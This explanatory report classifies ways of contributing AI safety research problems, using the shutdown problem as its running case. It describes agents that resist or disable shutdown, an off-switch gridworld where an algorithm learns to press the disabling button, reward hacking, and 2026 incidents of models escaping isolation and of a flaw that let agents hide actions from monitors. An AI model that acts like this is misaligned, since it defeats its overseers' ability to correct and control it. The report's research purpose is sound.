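# Discovery, formalization and infrastructure: three ways to contribute a research problem in AI safety

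## Three ways to contribute a research problem

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, and alignment is the part of it that tries to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend. The field needs solutions, but it also needs problems that people can work on. Problem formulation is the work of producing those problems. It comes in three kinds, which this report calls discovery, formalization and infrastructure. Researchers have done all three kinds of work on the worry that a machine might resist shutdown.

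### One worry, from remark to test

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess "will resist being turned off". It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety, even if nobody programs it to fear death. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) summarizes the reasoning. A robot that is off can't play chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to friends, but that people at his early lectures had stood up and shouted at him over it.

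The worry is older, but Omohundro's version is a fair example of discovery, which is noticing that a problem exists and describing it so that others can recognise it. A simple way to identify any of the three kinds of contribution is to ask what people could do after it that they could not do before. After a discovery, they could worry about the problem. This matters because an engineer who has never considered that a machine's goal might give it a reason to avoid being switched off will not look for that problem.

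Omohundro's readers could not yet say what a fix would look like. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford introduced a concept called safe interruptibility. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the difficulty lies in training an agent that does not learn to avoid its kill switch, since anyone can install one. This corrected newspaper reports, which had written about a "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI.

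In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already written down what success would require. They called an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. They then narrowed this to the shutdown problem, which is to design a capable agent that shuts down on request and neither prevents nor causes the request.

The agent in their model is an expected-utility maximizer. It assigns a number, a utility, to every outcome, weights each number by how likely the outcome is after a given action, and takes the action with the highest total. The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a first attempt at their own goals as a utility function, and they do not fully trust it, which is why they want the button. Their task is to combine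 it with another function that rewards shutting down, so that the result meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues the goals the programmers gave it.

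With this list, one can show exactly where a proposal fails. The simplest proposal gives the agent a fixed utility for shutting down after the programmers press the button, and its ordinary utility if they don't press it. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary work gives a utility of 10, shutdown gives 2, and the programmers press the button half the time. An agent that leaves the button alone can then expect 6. If it can jam the button at a loss of 1, it can expect 9, so it jams the button and violates requirement 2. If shutdown gives 20 instead, the agent does best by provoking the programmers into pressing the button, which violates requirement 3. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form.

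They then examine a more careful design, utility indifference, which adjusts the agent's payoff so that it always expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. The agent shuts down when told to and will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press. This seems to address Omohundro's worry, but the design fails requirement 4. If the agent writes software to run heavy machinery, it will not give up even the smallest amount of utility to make that machinery obey the shutdown command. Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five requirements.

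This is formalization, which means restating a noticed problem so that it is clear what would count as solving it or failing to. The five requirements made this clear only up to a point, since Soares and colleagues offer them as a minimum and admit that it is unclear how much effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour while it "otherwise" pursues its goals. Nayebi (2026) still paraphrases the list as the definition of corrigibility in a workshop paper published eleven years later.

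However, a list of requirements gives researchers nothing to run. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, released a set of small test environments as open-source software. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards (reinforcement learning). In the off-switch environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. Its path runs through a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing it there until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the freezing, but reaching it requires a detour.

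An agent earns more reward on average by pressing the button. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, the direct route takes 8 steps and the route by the button takes 12. So an agent that presses the button scores 38 every time, while an agent that leaves it alone scores 42 in half its episodes and roughly minus 100 in the rest. Leike and colleagues therefore added a performance function, a score that the agent never sees, which matches the reward only in uninterrupted episodes. Leaving the button alone is the better policy on that measure, because it scores 42 rather than 38.

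They trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the environment for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, which learns differently, ignored the interruptions, as earlier theory had predicted. It did so only after a small change to the code that determined which action it learned from when an interruption overrode its choice.

Infrastructure is software, datasets, trained models and test environments built so that people other than the builder can work on a problem. People could run an attempt the day after the gridworlds were released, and others have kept doing so. The 2026 experiments on 1-bit danger signals use five of the gridworlds, with an agent that receives a description of the layout and the rules but no mention of safety. They also include the same five dilemmas rebuilt as office-like tasks, such as a database migration and a compliance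 review. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also uses the gridworlds, with agents built on language models. A good score in such an environment is not yet a solution. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent trained using the hidden score would be no progress, and that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

Some problems are also much harder to express as gridworlds. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability and scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge unaided, because they found both difficult to express in this form. (Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that matters most here, explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it.) They did discuss training from human feedback as a possible remedy for badly specified rewards. In its usual form, people rate or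 compare samples of a system's behaviour, a learned model predicts their judgments, and the system is trained to score well on those predictions. An agent could learn this way that disabling an off switch is bad, provided the lesson carries over to switches it has not seen. The method depends on people's ability to judge the behaviour they are shown, so scalable oversight becomes necessary when they cannot judge it reliably.

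### Borderline items

The day-after tests apply to a field as a whole. A student who reads Omohundro tomorrow and starts to worry has not made a discovery, because the field already knew about the problem. The tests settle several awkward cases, and when they fail to, it is usually because one publication contains two contributions. How distinct the three kinds are in practice is a separate question.

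Coining a name for a problem can complete a discovery, because discovery includes putting the problem in a form others can recognise, and a worry without a name is hard to look up or pass on. *New paper* (2014), the October announcement of *Corrigibility* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation where three of the paper's four authors worked, presented corrigibility as "a new problem area". Omohundro had described the underlying worry six years before, so much of what was new was the name and the requirements that came with it. A name alone does not let anyone tell a solution from a failure, and it gives researchers nothing to run. If everyone already recognises the problem, a new name for it contributes nothing under any of the tests.

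Lists of open problems tend to get more credit than they deserve. In "AI Safety Gridworlds", Leike and colleagues list eight safety problems, each with a question, and say that most had already appeared in the literature. The closest to a discovery is the absent supervisor problem, in which an agent behaves well only when somebody is watching. Others had discussed versions of it, but Leike and colleagues knew of no technical work on it for reinforcement learning agents. A question such as how to get agents to minimise side effects also doesn't give researchers a way to tell when they have succeeded. This list contributes more than questions because each problem comes with a working environment and a score for the intended behaviour. The gridworlds are therefore infrastructure, and also a narrow sort of formalization, because each score fits its own environment and may not carry over to other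 instances of the same problem.

A demonstration that a real model fails is harder to classify, because it counts as discovery only if nobody had thought of the failure before. If somebody had predicted it, as Omohundro predicted resistance to shutdown, the demonstration is evidence for a known problem. Such evidence can be very valuable, and might have quietened objections from Omohundro's lecture audiences, but it doesn't identify a new problem. A demonstration also becomes infrastructure once its makers release the model and the set-up, so that others can reproduce the failure and try to repair it.

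Different people sometimes make those two contributions. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a faulty reward in the video game CoastRunners in 2016, and a year later Leike and colleagues reproduced the fault in a gridworld. In the gridworld, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can collect as much by moving back and forth over one tile as by sailing round the track. Clark and Amodei's report is at most a discovery under the day-after tests, and the gridworld is infrastructure for studying a known fault.

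An impossibility proof can contribute a problem as well as solve one. Once someone proves that no agent can meet a given set of requirements, people can reject a whole class of proposals without examining each one, and they know they must weaken at least one requirement to get any further. The proof therefore passes the test for formalization, because it solves the problem as stated and begins a restated one. Soares and colleagues prove only that particular ways of combining utility functions fail, which leaves open whether some other design could satisfy all five requirements. They also point to a tension between requirements 4 and 5, which seems the natural place to look for a stronger result.

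The last case, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, redefines safe interruptibility for systems in which several agents learn at once. The concern and the single-agent definition already existed, so the paper's contribution is only a formalization, though a useful one for anyone who works with more than one agent.

### Finding problems and solving them

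People in other fields have long distinguished finding a problem from solving it. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938), as quoted by Today in Science History, that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution". They thought a solution may take only mathematical or experimental skill, while raising new questions or seeing old problems from a new angle takes imagination. This is the judgment of two physicists rather than a finding, and it does not separate raising a question for the first time (discovery, in this report) from restating an old one (formalization).

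In the 1960s, the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi placed problems on a scale from "presented" to "discovered" according to how much of the problem is given at the start, how much of the method is already available, and how far people agree on what a good solution would be. These three factors correspond fairly well, in order, to what discovery, infrastructure and formalization supply.

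Their subjects were 31 male art students. Each came alone to a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book and a polished gearshift. He arranged whichever objects he liked on another table and drew them. (*The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, by the creativity researcher Keith Sawyer, gives the students one hour, but the psychologists reported that there was no time limit.) Before the student began drawing, an observer noted how many objects he handled, how unusual his choices were and how closely he examined them. Five artists and critics then rated the drawings for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value, without knowing who had made them.

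Students who explored more before they started to draw produced drawings that the judges found more original (a correlation of 0.54). The correlation between exploration and craftsmanship was only 0.28, which could easily be chance in a group of 31. The psychologists traced 27 of the students five years after graduation, and Sawyer reports that 8 of the 11 who had done the least problem-finding had left art altogether.

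The follow-up covered only 27 people from one art school, too few to be decisive, though Sawyer, who took his doctorate under Csikszentmihalyi, calls it that. The judges agreed only loosely, and the psychologists themselves warned against concluding that handling many objects causes originality. They also suspected that the habit helps only in a culture that values originality, as the art world of the time did.

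The setting also differs from AI safety research, and this matters more for AI safety than the size of the sample. Each student solved the problem he had found, and no two needed to find the same one. Once somebody states a research problem, anyone can work on it, so how much that person added depends partly on whether a colleague would have stated it the following year.

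## What it means that someone else would have done it

If a colleague would have stated the same problem a year later, the person who stated it first let everyone else start on it a year earlier. The value of that head start depends on the contribution's replaceability, meaning how likely someone else would be to supply an equivalent, and how soon, if its author did not. People who call a contribution replaceable often don't distinguish between whether a substitute would ever come, how late it would be, and how good it would be.

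If one person hadn't made a contribution, a substitute might have come soon after or decades later, and it might have differed from the original. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) gives the example of two teams, at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University, that each worked out the structure of the same pair of linked proteins in 2013. The Irvine team's structure became public in June and the Leiden team's nearly identical one in August, so without the Irvine team biologists would have had much the same answer two months later. By contrast, Immanuel Kant proposed in 1755 that the solar system formed from a diffuse cloud of matter, and Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed it again, in more detail, 41 years later.

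The two months and the 41 years are counterfactual delays, the time between when a contribution was made and when someone else would have made it. Both figures are estimates, since without Kant somebody other than Laplace might have had the idea sooner.

### Delays and deadlines

A simple model shows how lateness and the chance of never getting a substitute are related. Suppose that substitutes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. A rate of 0.5 means one every two years on average, and a rate of 0.05 means one every twenty. The chance that none has arrived after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Suppose also that people need the contribution within H years, perhaps because a company will release an AI system then, and that they have no use for it afterwards. Then:

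- The chance that no substitute comes in time is e^(−λH).
- The expected delay that the original author avoids is (1 − e^(−λH))/λ years. To get this, one adds up (integrates), over every moment before the deadline, the chance that people would still be waiting. If no substitute comes in time, the delay counts as H years.

| Substitutes a year (λ) | Deadline (H) | Expected delay avoided | Chance that none comes in time |
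|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 years | 2.0 years | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 10 years | 7.9 years | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 1.3 years | 37% |
| 0.05 | 2 years | 1.9 years | 90% |

The rates are illustrative and do not come from any measurement of AI safety research. With ten years to go, a contribution at the slower rate saves almost six years more than one at the faster rate. With two years to go it saves only about eight months more, because no contribution can save more than two years. The chance of never getting a substitute in time still differs by more than 50 percentage points, compared with 60 when the deadline is ten years away. So a short deadline shrinks the differences in delay while leaving large differences in the chance of never. (Extremely short deadlines shrink those too. With six months to go, the chances are 78% and 98%, and almost everything is hard to replace.)

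Which column matters more depends on how people benefit. A clear statement of the shutdown problem helps researchers in every year after it appears, so the delay is a reasonable measure of its contribution. But if a company needs a test for resistance to shutdown before a particular release, a test that arrives a month after the release is too late to inform it.

The model treats every substitute as equal to the original. One correction is to count only the substitutes that would be good enough. Suppose somebody produces a rough version of an idea every two years, but only one version in ten is good enough to use. Adequate substitutes then arrive at a rate of 0.05 per year rather than 0.5. So an idea can look easy to replace because several people are saying something like it, but still be hard to replace in a usable form. This calculation assumes that a poor version doesn't discourage anyone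 from writing a better one.

Competition can also make it more likely that someone else would have done the work, but make their version worse. In the most competitive races to solve a protein's structure, scientists uploaded their findings two months faster than for lower-priority proteins, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*. Hill and Stein report that this kind of rushing lowers the quality of the work.

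A substitute need not come from one person, either. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that other people would eventually rediscover what a scientific genius had found, but that it would take a number of them to do it. If nobody had written *Corrigibility*, one researcher might have supplied the name, another the list of requirements and a third the proofs. (How to share credit among contributions that need one another is a separate question.)

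Finally, λ depends on how many capable people are looking. Merton pointed out that historians usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others were working on the same problem without success, so nobody can say how many people it takes to make a solution likely. If a funder supports only one person working on a problem to avoid duplication, a discovery that looked inevitable may not happen for a long time. Researchers could cause the same delay if each leaves a problem alone because they assume somebody else is bound to state it.

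### Lists of repeated discoveries

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts. Sociologists call this a multiple, a discovery that two or more people make independently. A singleton is a discovery that only one person or team makes.

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. They collected the cases from histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics, biology and several other subjects, mostly from the last few centuries. They had to decide when two people had discovered the same thing. They left out the circulation of the blood because the contributions of Andrea Cesalpino and William Harvey seemed too different. They kept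 the pairing of Kant and Laplace, but noted that Laplace's account had more scientific detail.

The gaps between discoverers on the list also vary widely. Four people discovered sunspots in 1611, but Gregor Mendel's 1865 results on heredity weren't rediscovered until 1900. A discovery's place on the list therefore shows that a substitute came, but not that the substitute came soon or was as good.

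Merton (1961) went further, arguing in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples. He assembled 264 multiples, according to lecture slides by the economist Carolyn Stein. In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he held that singletons, rather than multiples, need "special explanation". Some of his evidence came from discoveries that scientists had kept to themselves. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings, for example, remained unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them.

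Merton also relied on how much scientists care about being first, which the historian John Hedley Brooke counts among his more plausible arguments. If scientists hurry to publish, they presumably believe that someone else is close behind, so many apparent singletons would have become multiples if the winner hadn't published first. This argument works only if scientists judge the risk well, and a survey suggests that they overestimate it. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a competitor was to beat them to publication after they had submitted a paper. The biologists put the chance at 27%, but it was actually about 3%.

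Both lists have a more basic problem. Ogburn recognised that once an invention is widely known, nobody has reason to invent it again, so the absence of a second inventor proves very little. This is a good reason not to count every singleton as irreplaceable, but it is not evidence that a substitute was on its way. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that the lists show only that multiples are possible. They were not compiled from a full survey of ideas, so they can't be used to calculate what share of discoveries are multiples.

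### How often two teams have the same idea

Hill and Stein found a field where something close to a full survey exists. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and journals require them to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing. The archive keeps the structure secret until its release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted two projects as a race if separate teams uploaded the same or a very similar molecule before either structure became public. The losing team had already finished, so it would almost certainly have supplied the answer if the winner had not.

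Among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, they found 1,611 races involving 3,279 projects, or about 5% of the total. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than they would have by winning, but the loser still received 44% of the pair's citations. Since structures usually become public soon, the winner had typically brought the answer forward by only a few months. Citations are therefore a poor guide to replaceability, because a paper can attract many of them even when a substitute is already in the archive.

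In these races, somebody has already posed the problem. A structural biologist knows which protein to study and what would count as finding its shape, and most competitors use the same method. Hill and Stein chose the field partly for this reason. They contrast it with economics, where two papers on whether a higher minimum wage affects employment can differ so much in method and setting that neither makes the other redundant. Their study is therefore good evidence about how replaceable solutions are in one field, but only indirect evidence about how replaceable problems are.

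Other ways of measuring simultaneous discovery also give low rates. Clancy describes a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians in which 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with more than six million successful applications over a similar period.

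Clancy uses these figures to estimate how long a substitute might take, in a calculation much like the model above. If somebody abandons an idea and the chance that another person publishes it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it in the next 20 years is 54–67%. On this evidence, even the slow rate in the table is too fast for an ordinary paper.

This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Hill and Stein's main count leaves out teams that were still working when a competitor's structure came out, and people who would have started later. Any of them could have done the work instead, so the true rate may be higher. Clancy also warns that the rate may rise over time as researchers fill in the knowledge around a missing idea, or fall as they move on to other subjects.

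Important ideas probably attract more substitutes than ordinary ones. Clancy reports that the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and that proteins with several independent discoverers led to more citations. If the yearly chance of a substitute is 10%, the chance that nobody supplies one in 20 years falls to 12%. But this applies to ideas whose importance people can see in advance. Clancy argues that ideas are most at risk of being lost when their importance becomes clear only in retrospect, because few people are looking for them.

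Separated scientific communities offer a more direct test, since people on one side can't simply read the other side's answer. During the First World War, scientists cited work from enemy countries far less, and judging by the titles of their papers, the two sides increasingly worked on different subjects. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in the United States who might know how to solve it. He later learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked a lot on that kind of problem.

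Clancy draws only cautious conclusions from this. The arrival of Soviet mathematics after the Cold War did not greatly change how many papers mathematicians published or how often others cited them. The most important ideas may have already crossed the border, or mathematicians on both sides may have found them. Either explanation would fit the view that people tend to duplicate ideas they can already see are important.

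### Looking for discoveries that nobody else was close to

In 2024, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that researchers study singletons, discoveries that nobody else was close to making, instead of multiples. He thought multiples were useful for learning which parts of scientific progress were predictable, but he argued that researchers who want to make a difference that others would not have made should look at singletons. One of his tentative examples was Claude Shannon's theory of information. The closest earlier work he knew of came about 20 years before Shannon's, and he thought nobody had come much closer in the meantime.

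One reply objected that a singleton is very hard to verify. If scientists take up a discovery at once, any competitor stops work or never starts, and nobody learns how close the competitor was. A singleton can be verified only if the discovery was neglected for a long time, as Mendel's was, but such a discovery may have changed little. Several other scientists rediscovered Mendel's laws decades later, and he got the credit for being first despite having had little influence in the meantime.

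This is a good objection to lists of singletons, but it is too strong as a general rule. Mendel's case shows that a contribution can be hard to replace for 35 years and still have little effect. Other work stays hidden for a while and then has a large effect. Another participant in the discussion suggested the example of Évariste Galois, who died in 1832 and whose work founded group theory, a branch of algebra, after it was published in 1846. The 14-year gap is some evidence of how long a substitute would have taken, but it is not conclusive, because Augustin-Louis Cauchy was working on related questions in the 1840s.

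Wentworth also relied on a different kind of evidence, the time before a discovery, when there was no answer yet to put competitors off. Suppose everything needed for an idea had been available for ten years and nobody had put it together. In the model, the chance of this is 61% at the slow rate and 0.7% at the fast one, which favours the slow rate by about 90 to 1.

This argument is weaker if the rate rose just before the discovery, as it may have. Three scientists rediscovered Mendel's laws in the same year after 35 years in which nobody had, which is very hard to explain with a constant rate. Something in biology had presumably changed. Another of Wentworth's examples, special relativity, has the same problem. Einstein later described the theory as "ripe for discovery in 1905", and a long wait before that date is little evidence of how long the wait would have been after it.

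The replies also included a reason to value discoveries that someone else would soon have made. Suppose scientists make one important discovery a year, they can make these discoveries only in order, and each is worth $1 billion a year from then on. Someone who makes one a year early also brings all the later ones forward by a year, so the world is $1 billion a year better off for as long as the sequence continues. Real research is rarely so orderly, but a delay in posing a problem can delay the people who would have worked on it.

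### What the records can show about problems

The historical records give the least direct help with discovery, because Ogburn and Thomas drew on histories of science, which mostly record findings and inventions rather than the first time somebody noticed a problem. People also can't knowingly race to notice a problem that nobody has seen. Clancy's point about ideas that look important only in retrospect gives some reason to expect few substitutes, since a problem can't look important before anyone has noticed it. The point applies much less to a worry that many people already share but nobody has stated clearly.

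Formalizations are hard to count because two people can make the same worry precise in different ways. Near-simultaneous formalization is possible in mathematics. Ogburn and Thomas list uniform convergence, a precise condition on infinite series that George Stokes and Philipp Ludwig von Seidel each formulated in 1847–48. In AI safety, somebody would first have to judge whether two lists of requirements describe the same problem. For example, a list that leaves out the requirement on successor agents may be a poor substitute for the one in *Corrigibility*, even if its author started from the same worry about shutdown.

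The records contain more about infrastructure, since Ogburn and Thomas's list includes the telescope, the microscope and the thermometer. Here too, the lack of a duplicate doesn't mean that nobody else could have built one, because researchers who can download a free test environment have little reason to build another. Near-simultaneous releases, as with some interpretability papers, are more informative because each team had done most of its work before it could use the other's.

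None of these records gives a rate for any of the three kinds of contribution, so they can't be used to rank the kinds. Judging a particular contribution requires knowing who else was working on it and how far they had got. It also helps to know how long the necessary ideas and tools had been available, and whether anything had recently made the work easier.

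## Discovery: noticing a problem

The historical records can't be used to rank the three kinds of contribution, so the case for discovery has to rest on how people notice problems. Someone has to think of the problem, judge it important and get others to see it, and people often manage one step without the next.

An idea can be hard to think of even when all its parts are already known. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), one commenter recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had all the pieces of a well-known model of how alien civilisations spread but had not put them together.

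People can also notice a fault without judging it important. In February 2026, the developers of Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, fixed a fault in its source code but did not release a new version. Nobody yet knew that attackers could use it to run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI discovered this months later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

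The hardest part of discovery may be getting others to see the problem. Omohundro noticed the shutdown problem and judged it important, but people still shouted at him.

Suppose somebody writes down a problem in 1990 and nobody reads the remark until 2020. Under the day-after test, the field did not discover the problem in 1990, because the remark didn't enable anyone else to worry about it. The field discovers it in 2020, and much of the credit belongs to whoever found the remark and explained why it mattered. If a second person had independently worked out the same problem in 2005 and made it known, the original remark would have contributed nothing. It would still be useful evidence about replaceability, since it would show that somebody could think of the problem in 1990 and that what the field lacked for the next 15 years was somebody to make the case for it.

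### Why nobody else might have noticed

Discovery is arguably the least replaceable kind of contribution, because if the one person who would have noticed a problem does something else, the problem could stay hidden for years. A funder can pay for a proof or a dataset, but can't commission work on a problem that nobody has noticed, and no user or customer will ask for it. Few people are looking for such problems.

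Funders can pay people to look for problems, though. In September 2026, after one of its research models gained limited internet access, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including the one in Brotli. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. But the people who ordered these searches already knew that agents might escape or avoid monitoring, and wanted new instances of a familiar kind of failure. It is much harder to commission a search for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

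Customers do complain about problems they can see. One of Dai's commenters pointed out that software companies have long rushed out releases, believing that users will find the bugs. Another described a failure that anyone could spot without specialist training. This commenter, who works with students considering media careers, had for years asked Microsoft's image generator for menthol cigarette advertisements aimed at toddlers, and reported that it had finally started to refuse.

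Customers are much less help with failures that look like successes, because a user who is happy with a wrong answer won't report it. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training from people's ratings described earlier. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he accepts that RLHF can produce models that avoid bad-looking behaviour but still do some things that only look fine.

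It is hard to say how many people are looking for new problems, since few would describe their work that way. Dai was puzzled that mathematicians had managed to build the general number field sieve, an intricate method of factoring large numbers, while nobody seemed to have written down a short argument about AI safety that almost anyone could have made. One commenter suggested that there are so many possible next steps from any state of knowledge, and so few specialists, that people can miss simple ideas while finding difficult ones. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many people are looking. It also leaves out people who come across a problem while doing something else, as engineers who run AI systems every day are bound to do.

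### Dai's argument about legible problems

The short argument that puzzled Dai concerns who can see a problem. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can understand it, so that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while it stands open. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, and there is a high risk that they will go ahead without a solution. Dai says that problems really lie on a spectrum and that he splits them in two for simplicity. (Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed him, describes illegible problems as crucial issues that are on almost nobody's radar. Under Dai's own definition, a problem can be familiar to researchers and still be illegible to the people who decide.)

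His argument then runs as follows:

1. Leaders hold back an AI system while they can see unsolved safety problems.
2. Researchers who solve legible problems therefore bring deployment forward, much as researchers who make AI more capable do.
3. Illegible problems don't hold anything back, so earlier deployment leaves less time to solve them.
4. Work on highly legible problems therefore does little to prevent a catastrophe, and may make one more likely.
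5. Anyone who makes an illegible problem legible gives leaders a reason to wait for a solution, which Dai considers almost as good as solving it.

Suppose leaders know of two problems, which researchers will solve in four and six years, but not of a third, which will take ten. They deploy in year six with the third problem unsolved. If extra effort solves the six-year problem in three years, they deploy in year four, and researchers have two fewer years to work on the hidden problem before deployment. If somebody makes the hidden problem legible instead, leaders wait until year ten and deploy with all three solved. Extra work on the four-year problem does no harm here, because leaders are waiting for the six-year one anyway. So the argument is mainly against work on whichever legible problem would be solved last.

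Dai ranks making a problem legible above trying to solve it while it is illegible, because developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they can't see. He adds that once a problem is legible, further work on solving it can become harmful if other problems are still illegible, so organisations should be ready to change direction.

He left examples of illegible problems out of the original post because he expected most readers to dismiss any real example or find it incomprehensible, which would have distracted them from the argument. Legible problems were easy to give examples of, such as a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons. After many requests, he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list that includes the possibility that power granted by AI will corrupt people's values. It also includes the worry that human morality is often a product of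 status games, so an AI system that faithfully amplified it might do frightening things.

Judging by the responses to Dai's argument, several people had probably already had the idea, but the field lacked a plain statement of it. Dai wrote that the argument came to him on waking, as he tried to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to work on alignment. He was astonished that nobody could cite an earlier explicit version after two or three decades of discussion. One commenter said that a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris contained the core of the argument, but admitted to interpreting the talk freely. Others thought that people had been acting on the idea for years. Dai said that failing to write the reasoning down is almost as bad as missing it.

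### Objections to the argument

Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected that competition would push companies to deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

Dai replied that one could replace "legible safety problems" with problems that are likely to hold back deployment, and the same conclusion would follow. But this change makes his advice harder to act on, because leaders must not only understand a hidden problem but also care about it enough to delay a product. His criticism also no longer applies to much safety work. One commenter argued that Anthropic would be very unlikely to slow down over a poor model spec, the document that sets out how its models should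 behave. If so, Carlsmith could improve the spec without hastening the deployment of any dangerous system.

Another objection is that people may neglect illegible problems for good reason. Perhaps the problems that leaders can understand are mostly the ones that matter, in which case Dai's advice would send scarce researchers to work on obscure puzzles. The commenter who raised this possibility suggested that most of Dai's philosophical problems could wait until somebody had built a highly capable AI system, as long as people could still correct it. Dai answered that human morality is unsettled, and the commenter conceded that corrigibility does not settle who gets to do the correcting.

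This objection is hard to answer in general. An important problem that nobody understands can look the same from outside as an unimportant one, so obscurity is a reason to examine a problem but not to assume it matters. A record of once-obscure problems that turned out to matter would help answer the objection. Dai says only that some of the problems on his list have become more legible over time, perhaps partly because of his efforts.

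Other commenters questioned the sharp line between explaining a problem and solving it. If a problem becomes legible gradually, the people trying to solve it may also make it clearer. For example, researchers who build a small model that shows a predicted failure learn how to fix the failure and can show it to leaders. One commenter argued that the best time to work on a catastrophic risk is probably when it is most legible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. Dai had assumed that legible and illegible problems were equally tractable, but they usually aren't.

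Christiano's counterargument, as Dai reports it, is that solving a less legible problem can require first solving more legible ones. Researchers may need to align current models before they can learn to align much more capable ones, so work on RLHF is worthwhile even if it also helps companies deploy their models. Dai doubts that the dependence is this strong, and asks whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

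In defending his RLHF work, Christiano makes a point that Dai's summary leaves out. Before 2017, he writes, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail at a deeper level. By making the method practical, Christiano and his colleagues made its deeper problems easier to see.

The harm depends on how much the work sped up AI development. Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Someone replied that the harm was far greater, crediting RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and comparing the effect of ChatGPT to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and that the public would have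 caught on by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. Nobody can test which of them is right. But Christiano's defence assumes that other people were about to do the same thing, which also makes the benefits of his work easier to replace.

John Wentworth, who proposed the study of singletons, agreed with much of Dai's conclusion but distrusted the reasoning. He is suspicious of any argument against doing something good that rests on other people reacting badly to it. He worries instead that the methods people use on legible problems often make illegible ones worse, and gives RLHF as his main example. If he is right, work on legible problems can do harm even if leaders are not waiting for solutions before they deploy AI.

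### Whether known problems held back deployment in 2026

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are a partial test of Dai's premise about leaders. In July, several of its models broke out of their isolation during an evaluation and attacked another company's systems. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI cited the July incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and delayed parts of Astra's release, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

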